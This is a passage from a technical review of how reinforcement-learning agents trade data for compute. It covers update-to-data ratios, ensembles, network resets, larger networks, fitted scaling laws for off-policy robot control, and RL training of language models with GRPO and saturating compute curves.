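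One cause is overestimation. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and the network's estimates are off by about 1 in random directions. The target uses the highest estimate, which will be about 6.5 on average, and later updates build on that inflated number. Trying the action would correct it, because the agent would get less than predicted, but at a high UTD ratio the network makes many updates before this happens. Chen and colleagues found that at a ratio of 20, SAC's errors fluctuated during training and differed widely between situations. An equal error everywhere would do little harm, because the same actions would still look best.

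Another cause is primacy bias, Nikishin and colleagues' term for an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages later learning. Replay encourages this because early experiences spend longer in the buffer. If the buffer keeps everything and the program samples it evenly, an experience from step 10,000 of a million-step run comes up nearly seven times as often as one from step 500,000.

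To test an extreme case, Nikishin and colleagues let a SAC agent collect 100 interactions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more interactions. In another experiment, an agent making nine updates per interaction failed to learn to run with a four-legged body. A freshly initialized copy trained on the first agent's stored experience improved quickly and approached the best possible performance, which showed that the first agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from them.

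Researchers call this inability to fit new targets plasticity loss. A value network's targets change whenever its estimates or behaviour change, whereas a language model's targets stay the same on every pass through its training text. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, argue that networks lose more of their ability to learn the more they are updated, so an agent with a high UTD ratio can lose that ability before it has collected enough data.

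### Ensembles

Chen and colleagues designed REDQ to reduce errors in the value estimates. It trains ten value networks with different random starting parameters. For every update, the program picks two at random and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. Taking the lower estimate counteracts overestimation, and training ten networks makes their average less noisy. The team proved, for a simplified version, that the average error depends on how many networks the program picks and not on how many it trains, so a developer can adjust the two numbers separately. On Ant, picking two worked best, and picking many more made the estimates so low that learning suffered.

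REDQ ran at a UTD ratio of 20. On four simulated robots, it needed 3 to 8 times fewer interactions than SAC to reach the same score:

| Task and score | SAC interactions | REDQ interactions | Value-network updates, REDQ relative to SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3,500 | 933,000 | 116,000 | 12 |
| Walker2d, 3,500 | 440,000 | 141,000 | 32 |
| Ant, 5,000 | 771,000 | 153,000 | 20 |
| Humanoid, 5,000 | 945,000 | 255,000 | 27 |

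The last column follows from the two designs. For each interaction, REDQ updates ten value networks 20 times each (200 updates), while SAC updates two value networks once each (2 updates). REDQ therefore makes 100 times as many value-network updates per interaction, but over fewer interactions. The networks are the same size, so the extra updates roughly indicate the extra compute, though they overstate it somewhat because both methods update the actor only once per interaction.

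This is a lot of extra computation for a laboratory whose simulator takes little compute to run. But REDQ was faster than MBPO, the leading alternative at the time, which learns a model of the environment and trains partly on experience the model generates. The two performed about equally well with the same number of interactions, and MBPO took roughly 75 percent longer to run. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still calls REDQ's large ensemble computationally intensive and aims for a smaller one. Chen and colleagues had already found that five networks gave much of the benefit on Ant.

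### Resets

Nikishin and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy: periodically resetting the last layers of the network to random values while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, whose networks are small, they reset all the layers every 200,000 steps. The score drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, because the reset network can train on the data already in the buffer. When they emptied the buffer as well, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

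Resets take no extra compute, and they made high UTD ratios usable. These are SAC's average scores on the ten control tasks:

| UTD ratio | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With resets, nine updates per interaction gave a score 26 percent higher than the best score without resets. Going from 9 to 32 updates gave a gain well within the margin of error, and beyond 32 the score fell. At 256, the agent did about as well as ordinary SAC with one update per interaction. Resets raised the limit on useful updates but did not remove it, and stronger weight decay has the same effect when training on repeated text.

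Resets help, but their success doesn't settle why agents fail. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, argue that agents need a low TD error, the gap between estimate and target, on interactions they didn't train on. In their view, any regularization method from supervised learning can help if it lowers this error. But Nikishin and colleagues found that SAC performed worse with either of two standard methods, penalizing large parameters and randomly switching off parts of the network, than with no regularization. Later agents benefited from weight decay, though they combined it with resets and larger networks.

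D'Oro and colleagues tied resets to the number of updates instead of the number of interactions, so that an agent with a higher UTD ratio resets more often. They tested the method on the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 interactions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a professional tester who had practised for two hours. Their agent, SR-SPR, scored 0.631 at a UTD ratio of 16. The agent it was based on, SPR, scored 0.337 at a ratio of 2.

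They also found a limit, because an agent that makes a hundred updates between interactions is close to learning from a fixed dataset. In a thread about the work, D'Oro (2023) reported that an agent can do some of its updates without collecting new experience, "but not too much", and that even a tiny amount of fresh experience matters.

### Larger networks

Larger networks had improved Hilton and colleagues' on-policy agents but often made off-policy agents worse. The forum post *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* gives this decline as the reason most RL networks had stayed below 50 million parameters, and mentions ordinary SAC as an agent that larger networks could harm.

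Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, looked for the conditions under which a larger network helps when data are scarce. As they widened the networks, SR-SPR's performance peaked at one to two times the standard width and then collapsed, while their agent, BBF, kept improving up to about four times. BBF combines a 15-layer network with a UTD ratio of 8, weight decay and harsher resets, which move the early layers halfway to random values instead of a fifth of the way. After each reset, its targets at first add up ten steps of real rewards before relying on the network's guess, which speeds up learning. The number of steps then shrinks to three, which makes the final estimates more accurate. *Bigger, Better, Faster* ranks the larger network as the most important ingredient, followed by the higher UTD ratio and then the resets.

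BBF scored 1.045 on Atari 100k, slightly above the human tester, although it beat the tester in only 12 of the 26 games. Each run took ten hours on half of an A100 data-centre GPU, or about 5 GPU-hours. SR-SPR took about 6 GPU-hours and needed about five times as many interactions to reach human-level performance. EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and searches ahead, had scored 1.020, but it took 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 processor cores.

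BBF is a better algorithm than SR-SPR, since it scored far higher with slightly less compute, and a better algorithm lowers the whole fixed-performance curve. Measuring the trade-off between data and compute means finding the slope of that curve, which requires comparing the same agent at different settings. Schwarzer and colleagues provide one such comparison. On 55 games, BBF at a UTD ratio of 8 roughly matched DQN's final score after 100,000 interactions, which took 800,000 updates. At a ratio of 2, it reached that score in fewer than 200,000 interactions, and so with fewer than 400,000 updates. Saving at most half of the interactions therefore took at least twice the updates. These are only two approximate points, but they suggest that saving data through extra updates took more compute than saving it through wider networks did in Hilton and colleagues' study, where halving the data took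 27 to 97 percent more compute.

### Larger networks or more updates

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the two ways of using compute. Its agent, BRO, is a version of SAC for simulated robots. BRO's value network has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size, and relies on weight decay, full resets and layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale. BRO explores optimistically, favouring actions that might turn out to be very good. It also drops the usual practice of taking the lower of two value estimates. With enough regularization, overestimation was no longer a problem, and this pessimism only slowed learning.

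The regularization was essential. On the hardest tasks, which involve a simulated dog, an unregularized network of ordinary design achieved a return of 167, compared with 764 for BRO's network. The average TD error reached tens of millions in the unregularized network and 0.38 in BRO's.

A grid of experiments combined five network sizes, from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, with five UTD ratios, from 1 to 15. Increasing either one improved performance within a million interactions. Network size helped much more, though its gains levelled off at about 5 million parameters. A network with 26 million parameters and one update per interaction clearly outperformed a small network with 15 updates per interaction, in a third of the time.

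If the small network was the smallest in the grid, the large one did about three times as much arithmetic and finished sooner only because more of its work ran in parallel. A 5-million-parameter network at a ratio of 1 would do about 40 percent less arithmetic than the small one at a ratio of 15. Since the gains had mostly levelled off by that size, it would probably have outperformed the small one too. For language models, by contrast, a few extra passes over the text saved data using less compute than a larger model did.

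BRO's default version makes ten updates per interaction. On seven dog and humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2, the best model-based agent, needed about 2.5 times as many interactions to match BRO. Across all 40 tasks, BRO ran about 25 percent faster than TD-MPC2. A version of BRO with two updates per interaction took no longer to run than standard SAC and performed far better.

Scaling the actor did not help and sometimes hurt. The other refinements, such as optimistic exploration, also stopped helping in the largest networks, although resets still helped a little. Nauman and colleagues concluded that a larger network can largely replace algorithmic tricks, and that network size and UTD ratio are "interchangeable to some degree".

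### No formula for the exchange

By 2024, researchers agreed that an off-policy agent could save data by using more compute, provided that the developer kept the value network trainable. D'Oro described the UTD ratio as easy to raise when data are expensive and lower when compute is. But nobody could calculate the right ratio for a new task, so researchers trained agents at many ratios to find a good one. Most reported the score after a fixed number of interactions, which doesn't show how many interactions the extra compute saved.

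Researchers could not explain the few regularities they noticed. BBF scored about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR at every UTD ratio that Schwarzer and colleagues tried, as if the gains from a better network and from more updates added up. They had not expected this and called for further study. It was also unclear how the remedies combine. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) describes the combination of ensembles with BBF's larger networks as still largely unexplored. In 2025, Rybkin and colleagues fitted the first law for the exchange of data for compute, which predicts how many interactions an agent needs to reach a given score at each UTD ratio.

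## A measured trade-off between interactions and compute, 2025

Rybkin and colleagues fixed a target score and measured how many interactions an off-policy agent needs to reach it at different UTD ratios. They write the ratio as σ. The network stayed the same size throughout, so the only way to use more compute was to make more updates on stored experience. They used 12 simulated robot tasks from three benchmarks, each with its own algorithm:

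| Benchmark | Tasks | Algorithm | Parameters | UTD ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 7, such as making a humanoid stand up | BRO | 4.9 million | 0.25 to 8 |
| OpenAI Gym | 4, such as making a four-legged robot run | SAC | 150,000 | 0.5 to 8 |
| Isaac Gym | 1, pushing an object with a robot arm | PQL | 2 million | 1/65,536 to 1/1,024 |

PQL (parallel Q-learning) is an algorithm for simulators that run many robots at once. These simulators can quickly produce billions of interactions, so PQL makes very few updates per interaction.

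RL scores go up and down during training, which makes it hard to tell when an agent has reached a target. The team rescaled every task's score to run from 0 to 1,000, averaged the learning curves over 5 to 10 random seeds, and replaced each average with the closest curve that never falls. They measured data as the number of interactions at which that curve first reached the target.

### The data law and the compute law

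The number of interactions needed to reach a given score fits the formula

D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

D_min is the data floor, the number of interactions the agent would need even with unlimited updates. The second term is the extra experience it needs because its updates are limited. On DeepMind Control, α is 0.74, so doubling the number of updates per interaction cuts the second term by 40 percent and leaves the floor unchanged. Rybkin and colleagues expected this shape because more updates should extract more from each interaction, but learning a task should still require some minimum amount of experience. They leave open whether the formula has a theoretical justification and whether a better formula exists.

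The compute is

C ≈ 10 × N × B(σ) × σ × D(σ)

where N is the number of parameters and B is the batch size. Each interaction leads to σ updates, and each update processes B stored interactions. The factor is 10 instead of 6 because each update of a value network takes three predictions, where a language model's takes one.

Batch size doesn't appear in the compute formula for language models because a larger batch only groups the same tokens into fewer updates. With a replay buffer, each update draws a new batch from old experience, so a larger batch means more reuse. The average interaction is used in training σ × B times. For the humanoid that learns to stand, the best batch size at σ = 1 is about 450, so the agent trains on each interaction about 450 times on average, while most language models make only a handful of passes over their data. Fu, Rybkin and Kumar (2025), in *Scaling Laws for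 Value-Based RL*, estimate that a typical agent trains far more often on its earliest interactions, about 2,700 times on each.

### Why more updates need smaller batches and smaller steps

Extra updates can make an agent worse, as work on REDQ and resets had shown. Rybkin and colleagues handled this by choosing the best batch size and learning rate separately for each UTD ratio. Both fell as the ratio rose:

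- On DeepMind Control, the best batch size fell as σ^−0.47 and the best learning rate as σ^−0.26.
- On OpenAI Gym, the exponents were −0.33 and −0.30.

Going from one update per interaction to eight therefore reduces the best batch size by 62 percent on DeepMind Control and by half on Gym, and the best learning rate by a little over 40 percent on both.

The best batch size falls as the UTD ratio rises because of overfitting. The team compared the network's error on randomly chosen old experience with its error on the 16 newest interactions. The gap grew with both the UTD ratio and the batch size, since raising either makes the network train more often on the same interactions. Smaller batches counteract the effect of extra updates. On DeepMind Control, making eight times as many updates with the best batch size reuses each interaction only about three times as often.

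The learning rate falls because of plasticity loss, in which large steps towards current targets move the parameters to values from which it is harder to fit later targets. Rybkin and colleagues used the overall size of the parameters as a sign of plasticity loss, and found that this size grew with both the UTD ratio and the learning rate.

In supervised learning, developers usually choose the learning rate and batch size together. In this study, the best values of the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The best batch size was also only weakly related to the critical batch size estimated from the noise in the updates, a method that McCandlish and colleagues had used successfully for on-policy agents.

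The paper describes a strong link between each setting and the UTD ratio, but an appendix to the conference version by Rybkin and colleagues gives correlations of only −0.40 for batch size and −0.46 for learning rate. The settings follow the trend only loosely, probably because a range of values works about equally well.

### From one update per interaction to eight

The published constants give the exchange rate. On DeepMind Control,

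D(σ) = D_min × [1 + (σ/0.45)^−0.74]

At σ = 1, the second term in the brackets is 0.45^0.74, or 0.554, so the agent needs 1.554 times the floor. At σ = 8, the term shrinks by a factor of 8^0.74, or 4.66, to 0.119, so the agent needs 1.119 times the floor, a saving of 28 percent. Compute is multiplied by 8 for the extra updates, by 0.376 for the smaller batches and by 0.72 for the shorter run, so it rises to 2.17 times its level at σ = 1.

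For Gym, the constants are 4.02 in place of 0.45 and −0.69 in place of −0.74. The same steps give a saving of 55 percent for 1.81 times the compute. Other ratios work the same way, with data and compute relative to σ = 1:

| UTD ratio | Data, DeepMind Control | Compute, DeepMind Control | Data, Gym | Compute, Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.24 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.61 | 0.55 | 1.40 |
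| 8 | 0.72 | 2.17 | 0.45 | 1.81 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 2.46 |
| unlimited | 0.64 | unlimited | 0.28 | unlimited |

For each benchmark, the columns give points along a curve of constant performance, and the UTD ratio determines where each point falls. The last two rows are extrapolations beyond the main range of ratios.

The floor is 36 percent below the starting point on DeepMind Control and 72 percent below on Gym. BRO has a larger, heavily regularized network and probably already learns most of what it can from each interaction at σ = 1. SAC has a small network and more left to learn, so extra updates help it more.

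The compute formula leaves out the actor, which the agent updates once per interaction regardless of the UTD ratio. The team counts 12 operations per parameter for each stored interaction in that update, compared with 10 for the value network. If the actor were as large as the value network, including it would more than double the compute at σ = 1 but add little at σ = 8. Total compute on Gym would then be about the same at both ratios, so the figure of 1.81 is probably too high. The omission should matter less for BRO, which enlarges only its value network.

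### Where the compute-optimal point is

Substituting the data law and the batch-size law into the compute formula gives two terms that depend on σ, the ratio of updates to interactions. On DeepMind Control, the term for the minimum number of interactions grows as σ^0.53, and the term for interactions above that minimum shrinks as σ^−0.21. Total compute is lowest at the ratio where the growth of the first term offsets the decline of the second. Below that ratio, the agent needs so many more interactions that making fewer updates on each one no longer saves compute.

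Compute has a minimum only if the exponents of the data law and the batch-size law add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.21 on DeepMind Control and 1.02 on Gym. Because the Gym sum is so close to 1, the second term is almost constant there, which explains why Rybkin and colleagues saw compute level off at low ratios.

For DeepMind Control, the formula gives a compute-optimal point of about one update for every eight interactions, half the lowest ratio the team ran. From that point, halving the data would take only about 18 percent more compute, and the floor would be at 28 percent of the starting data. That figure is sensitive to the exponents, and would be about 15 to 17 percent if either exponent were 0.1 smaller.

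### Putting a price on interactions

The curve doesn't tell a developer which ratio to use, because that depends on how expensive the interactions are. Rybkin and colleagues combine the two resources in a budget:

F = C + δ × D

Here δ is the number of FLOPs that one interaction counts as. They chose it to mimic running time, using 10 billion FLOPs for DeepMind Control, 5 billion for Gym and only 10,000 for Isaac Gym, where the simulator is extremely fast. Hilton and colleagues' constant for the compute of the environment serves the same purpose. A developer could also base δ on monetary cost, such as the price of an hour on a real robot.

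At σ = 1, a humanoid learning to stand needs about 590,000 interactions, and training takes 22 billion FLOPs for each one. The team counts each interaction as equivalent to 10 billion FLOPs, and the formula then gives a best ratio of about 0.6. If each interaction counted for ten times as much, the best ratio would be about 3. At a hundred times as much, it would be about 17, which is higher than any ratio the team tested on this benchmark.

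Returns can't be extrapolated smoothly, so instead of predicting scores, the team found the smallest budget that reaches each of several target scores, and the UTD ratio that achieves it. On DeepMind Control, the best ratio scaled as the budget to the power −0.53. With ten times the budget, the best ratio is about 30 percent of what it was, and training compute per interaction falls by almost half. In language models, compute per token rises with the budget because a larger budget allows a larger model. Part of this difference may arise because the RL experiments kept the network fixed, so a larger budget could only go toward more updates or more interactions.

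### How well the law predicted new runs

The team tested the data law on Gym by leaving out some of the five UTD ratios, refitting the law to the rest and predicting the results for the missing ones. The average error was 7.8 percent when they left out the two ratios that take the most compute, and 10.6 percent when they left out the two that take the most data. These errors are small compared with the savings in the table, but the test is limited because it fits a curve with three constants to only three ratios, although each ratio has results from four tasks.

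The team also held out the two largest budgets and predicted the best UTD ratio for them. The predictions matched well on all three benchmarks. The team excluded runs at σ = 8 on DeepMind Control from this test because BRO's periodic resets add noise to the scores.

The success depended partly on choosing the batch size and learning rate well. Researchers usually tune both at one UTD ratio and keep them for all others. On Gym, agents with the predicted settings needed less data at those other ratios than agents tuned the usual way, and the advantage grew at high ratios. Badly chosen settings would therefore make extra updates look less useful than they are, much as a poorly chosen learning rate schedule made short runs look worse in Kaplan's study.

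### Adding model size

Fu and colleagues, many of them from the same team, then let the network's size vary as well. Their law is

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

The new third term is the extra experience an agent needs because its network is small. Unlimited updates would remove only the second term, and an unlimited network would remove only the third, so neither alone can reduce the experience needed to D_min.

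They ran most of their experiments with BRO. On four tasks, they trained agents at every combination of four UTD ratios, four or five network widths and a range of batch sizes, with at least five seeds each. Three of these tasks come from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, such as crawling and standing. The fourth is the humanoid standing task from DeepMind Control. They also reused Nauman and colleagues' results on 13 more tasks, all with a batch size of 128. To check another design, they ran two HumanoidBench tasks with SimbaV2, a different regularized network.

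The published constants for the four main tasks show how much each method saves. Each row starts from a network of 2.3 million parameters that makes one update per interaction:

| Task | Data saved by 8 times the updates | Data saved by 8 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 15% | 30% |
| Pole task | 20% | 24% |
| Standing, HumanoidBench | 17% | 31% |
| Standing, DeepMind Control | 36% | 9% |

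A larger network saves more on the three HumanoidBench tasks, but extra updates save far more on the last task. Fu and colleagues had already noticed that, on this last task, a network of width 2,048 did worse than one of width 1,024 at low UTD ratios. They recommend starting a new task with a larger network and a mild increase in the UTD ratio, but warn that the best mix depends on the task.

Scaling both the UTD ratio and the network takes less data than scaling only one. The team compared how much data agents needed to reach the same score with the same compute. Agents that scaled only the UTD ratio needed 26 percent more data on average than agents with the best mix, and agents that scaled only the network needed 11 percent more. The medians were 18 and 11 percent, so a few tasks with large increases raised the first average.

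The condition for the best mix has the same form as in the Chinchilla law:

α × (a/σ)^α = β × (b/N)^β

At the best mix, a 1 percent increase in updates saves as many interactions as a 1 percent increase in network size.

Across the four tasks, the law's average error was 10.0 percent on the combinations used to fit it, 14.9 percent on combinations between them and 18.0 percent on larger networks or higher UTD ratios. The second group included runs at a UTD ratio of 12, above the highest fitted ratio of 8, so some of those predictions were also extrapolations. The errors grow slowly with distance from the fitted runs, which suggests that the law describes a general pattern. But an error of 18 percent is about as large as the saving from extra updates on the three HumanoidBench tasks.

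### Why large batches hurt small networks

Fu and colleagues found that the best batch size also increases with network size. On the crawling task with one update per interaction, their fitted formula gives a best batch size of about 300 for a network of 2.3 million parameters and about 1,170 for one eight times as large. In language-model training, by contrast, model size has little effect on the critical batch size.

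Ordinary overfitting doesn't fit the evidence. The team held out a set of interactions for validation and measured the TD error on both the training and validation sets. Larger networks had lower errors on both, with no sign of memorising their data. Larger batches also lowered the training error for every size of network, but for networks of width 256 and 512, the validation error stopped falling or rose as batches grew.

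Fu and colleagues call the harm that large batches do to small networks TD-overfitting, and they attribute it to the poor targets small networks generate. A small network has to use the same internal features for many different situations, so correcting its estimate for one situation disturbs its estimates for others. Those disturbed estimates then become targets for later updates. With a small batch, the updates are too noisy to follow the bad targets closely. A large batch makes each update more precise, so the network fits the bad targets more accurately and drifts further from the true values. A larger network can represent situations separately, so it benefits from the extra precision.

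To test the idea, they trained a second value network, a passive critic, alongside the main one. The passive critic learned to match the main network's targets but did not affect those targets or the agent's actions. They could therefore vary the size of the network that made the targets separately from the size of the one that learned from them.

When a small main network made the targets, the passive critic had a high validation error, and widening it from 512 to 2,048 helped only slightly. When the main network had a width of 2,048, passive critics of width 512 or 1,024 matched its targets quite well. The size of the network making the targets mattered much more than the size of the passive critic, as the explanation predicts.

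The test does not rule out that some of the passive critic's lower error comes from the data instead of the targets. The main network also guides the agent's behaviour, so a larger one collects different and probably better experience, which the passive critic also trains on. Varying the target network while keeping the collected experience fixed would separate the two effects.

The exact batch size matters less than the trend. The fitted rule missed the best batch size by 49 percent on average, but training with a batch up to twice the best size took only about 16 percent more data. Training with batches 8 to 16 times too small took 52 percent more. Agents that used the best mix of updates and network size but kept a constant batch size needed 3 percent more data.

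### What batch size does to the compute count

Fu and colleagues' compute formula, σ × N × D, leaves out batch size because a chip can process a larger batch in parallel without taking much longer. Rybkin and colleagues include batch size when they count compute. This choice greatly changes the exchange rate between interactions and compute, since extra updates call for smaller batches and larger networks call for bigger ones.

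On the crawling task, before accounting for batch size, using eight times the parameters reduces the data needed by 30 percent and takes 5.6 times the compute, while using eight times the updates reduces it by 15 percent and takes 6.8 times the compute. With the fitted batch sizes included, the larger network takes about 22 times the compute and the extra updates only about 3.7 times. Keeping the smaller batch with the larger network would lose most of the data saving, since a batch a quarter to half of the best size needed about 26 percent more data on average. Larger networks are therefore the better choice for finishing quickly on a powerful chip, but their advantage over extra updates is much less certain when the aim is to use the fewest FLOPs.

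### Comparison with the supervised laws

Both RL laws have diminishing returns from compute and a data floor, like the Chinchilla law. The exchange rates are also in a similar range, although the starting points differ:

| Setting | Use of extra compute | Compute needed with half the data | Data floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, Epoch's fit | Larger model | 1.26 | 14% |
| On-policy agents, Hilton and colleagues | Larger network | 1.27 to 1.97 | 9% to 38% |
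| Gym, starting at σ = 1 | More updates | 1.57 | 28% |
| DeepMind Control, starting at σ = 1 | More updates | Impossible | 64% |
| DeepMind Control, starting at the compute-optimal ratio | More updates | 1.18 | 28% |

The first two rows start at the compute-optimal point, where saving data takes the least extra compute. The rows for Gym and for DeepMind Control at σ = 1 start at a common setting that already uses more compute than the minimum. The last row is the fairest comparison with the language models, but it depends on extrapolation.

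Doubling data reuse appears to save less data in online reinforcement learning than in language modeling. A language model that makes two passes over a text instead of one can reach the same loss with about half as much unique text. An agent that makes two updates per interaction instead of one needs 14 percent fewer interactions on DeepMind Control and 27 percent fewer on Gym. Even at one update per interaction (σ = 1), an agent uses each interaction hundreds of times, so it already has the large savings from the first few uses.

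A more basic difference is that the Chinchilla law's penalties for model size and data add up to a loss, while the terms in Fu and colleagues' law add up to a number of interactions. Under the Chinchilla law, a model that is too small can never reach the target loss. Fu and colleagues' law implies that any network, however small, can reach the target with enough experience. That can't be true of a network with ten parameters, so the law must fail for small enough networks.

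In every fit that Fu and colleagues publish, at least one of the two exponents is below 1, so the formula has no compute-optimal point under their way of counting compute. In the formula, using fewer updates or a smaller network always reduces compute and requires more interactions, and this trade-off has no limit. A developer can find the best mix only after setting a maximum amount of data or a price for each interaction.

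The Chinchilla law also uses one set of constants for every loss, whereas the RL laws need new constants for each target score. Fu and colleagues fitted their law separately at 20 scores for each task. The budget can link these separate curves, as intrinsic performance did for Hilton and colleagues, but it counts interactions as well as compute.

### How far the laws can be trusted

Both studies trained BRO on the standing humanoid task, and their fitted laws agree within the range they tested but differ widely outside it. For a network of 4.9 million parameters, Rybkin and colleagues' constants give 590,000 interactions at σ = 1 and 425,000 at σ = 8. Fu and colleagues' constants give about 700,000 and 434,000 for a similar target score. But the minimum for that network is 380,000 interactions under the first law and about 68,000 under the second.

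An agent that needs 430,000 interactions is therefore either almost at its floor or six times above it, depending on the fit. The floor depends on how the curve behaves at UTD ratios far above those tested, and several quite different curves fit the measurements equally well. The estimated savings from moderate increases in compute are much more reliable than the estimated floors, as they are for language models.

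The exponents have the same weakness. Across the four main tasks, Fu and colleagues' exponent for updates runs from 0.15 to 2.53. The tasks may really differ this much, but fitting to a narrow range of ratios would also produce such a spread. For the pole task, the fitted floor is less than 1 percent of the interactions the agent needs at σ = 1, and the runs could hardly have established a floor that low. Rybkin and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by sharing exponents across all the tasks in a benchmark, but doing so hides differences between tasks.

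Fu and colleagues couldn't predict the best UTD ratio and network size for a given budget, even after running at least 50 seeds for every combination on the crawling task. They could predict the total compute and data much more accurately. Many combinations are nearly as good as the best one, so a developer loses little by choosing any of them, just as a language-model developer loses little by missing the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

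The highest UTD ratio in either study was 16, but according to *R2R2* (2026), a paper on reusing experience, recent off-policy algorithms often use a ratio of about 20. Rybkin and colleagues also did not cover how the strength of weight decay and the timing of resets should change with the UTD ratio, although weight decay and resets both help agents tolerate more updates.

Every task involved controlling a simulated robot with a reward signal available, and in most of them the agent read the robot's joint positions directly instead of camera images. Fu and colleagues list image and language tasks as future work. Zheng and colleagues argue that no scaling law holds for arbitrary RL environments, so the constants measured on walking and standing tasks may be a poor guide to tasks where the agent must first find the rewards.

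Off-policy methods may not be the right choice for some robot tasks. *QTOP* (2026) studied motion tracking, in which a simulated humanoid learns to copy recorded human movements, and off-policy algorithms did poorly there despite heavy tuning. The paper also fitted a law for compute and data, but its data are the recorded movements, which exist before training starts. Up to about 700 GPU-hours, doubling the compute reduced the tracking error more than doubling the number of recordings did.

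## Reinforcement learning of language models, 2025 and 2026

After pre-training a language model to predict text, developers now usually train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A video game agent's only data are its interactions with the environment, but a language model in this stage has two kinds of data, which extra compute can replace to different degrees.

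### Problems and rollouts

Each training problem comes with a known answer or a test that can check answers. Problems come from outside the model, and a specialised field may have few of them. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem by the model being trained. The model generates its own rollouts, so a developer needs only more compute to get more of them.

Generating rollouts takes most of the compute, because a model produces them one token at a time. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes around 80 percent of training time. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the compute for generating rollouts as the main constraint when a model answers in a single turn, without an outside simulator.

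This changes the trade-off between data and compute. Training a simulated robot with more updates per interaction saves data but uses more compute. A language model that needs fewer rollouts can save both, because generating rollouts also takes compute. The developer then chooses between generating new rollouts and learning more from old ones. The trade-off keeps its original form only for training problems and for tasks with a slow outside environment.

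Doubling the size of a language model roughly doubles the compute for every rollout, because the model generates its own data. When a network learns to play a game, making it larger does not change the compute needed to run the game itself.

Most of the studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The model writes a group of rollouts for each problem, and the training program compares each one with the rest of its group:

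advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. The update makes the tokens in attempts with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in attempts with negative advantages less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

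### A law with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how performance grows with compute in this setting, and took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, on another 1,000 problems held out from training. In a standard run, each update used 48 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. Of the run's 80 GPUs, 64 generated rollouts and 16 did the training.

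The pass rate R after C GPU-hours followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula is approximately A minus a power-law term, which is the form of the pre-training laws.

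However, the exponent is much larger than in those laws. In a standard run B is 1.92, so doubling the compute late in training removes about three quarters of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Doubling the data in the Chinchilla law removes only 22 percent of the data penalty. An RL run therefore quickly gets close to its ceiling and then gains little from more compute.

Khatri and colleagues used the formula to forecast a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted it to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the earliest stage, and the resulting curve closely matched the rest of the run. The curve had a ceiling of 64.5 percent. Refitting to the whole run raised the ceiling to 65.5 percent, a change within the margin of about 2 points that they had found by repeating a smaller run three times. This is a weaker test than the doubling of compute suggests, because under the fitted curve the run had already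 made 93 percent of its possible gain by the halfway point. However, an ordinary power law fitted to the same stretch wrongly predicted a ceiling of 100 percent.

### What moves the ceiling

Several changes gave the run a higher ceiling, but the run then needed more compute to approach it. The published constants give these figures, where the last column is C_mid × 9^(1/B):

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours for half the gain | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
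|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,300 | 36,000 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,900 | 40,000 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,200 | 16,000 |

With longer answers or larger batches, the 8-billion-parameter model improves more slowly at first but overtakes the standard run later. A developer who compared the methods only in short runs would choose the wrong one.

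Details of the training program also affected the ceiling. The GPUs that write rollouts and the GPUs that train on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which introduces small errors into the updates. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. So did replacing the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes, though by a separate amount. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had the same ceiling, within the margin of error, and they differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Whether a choice moves the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

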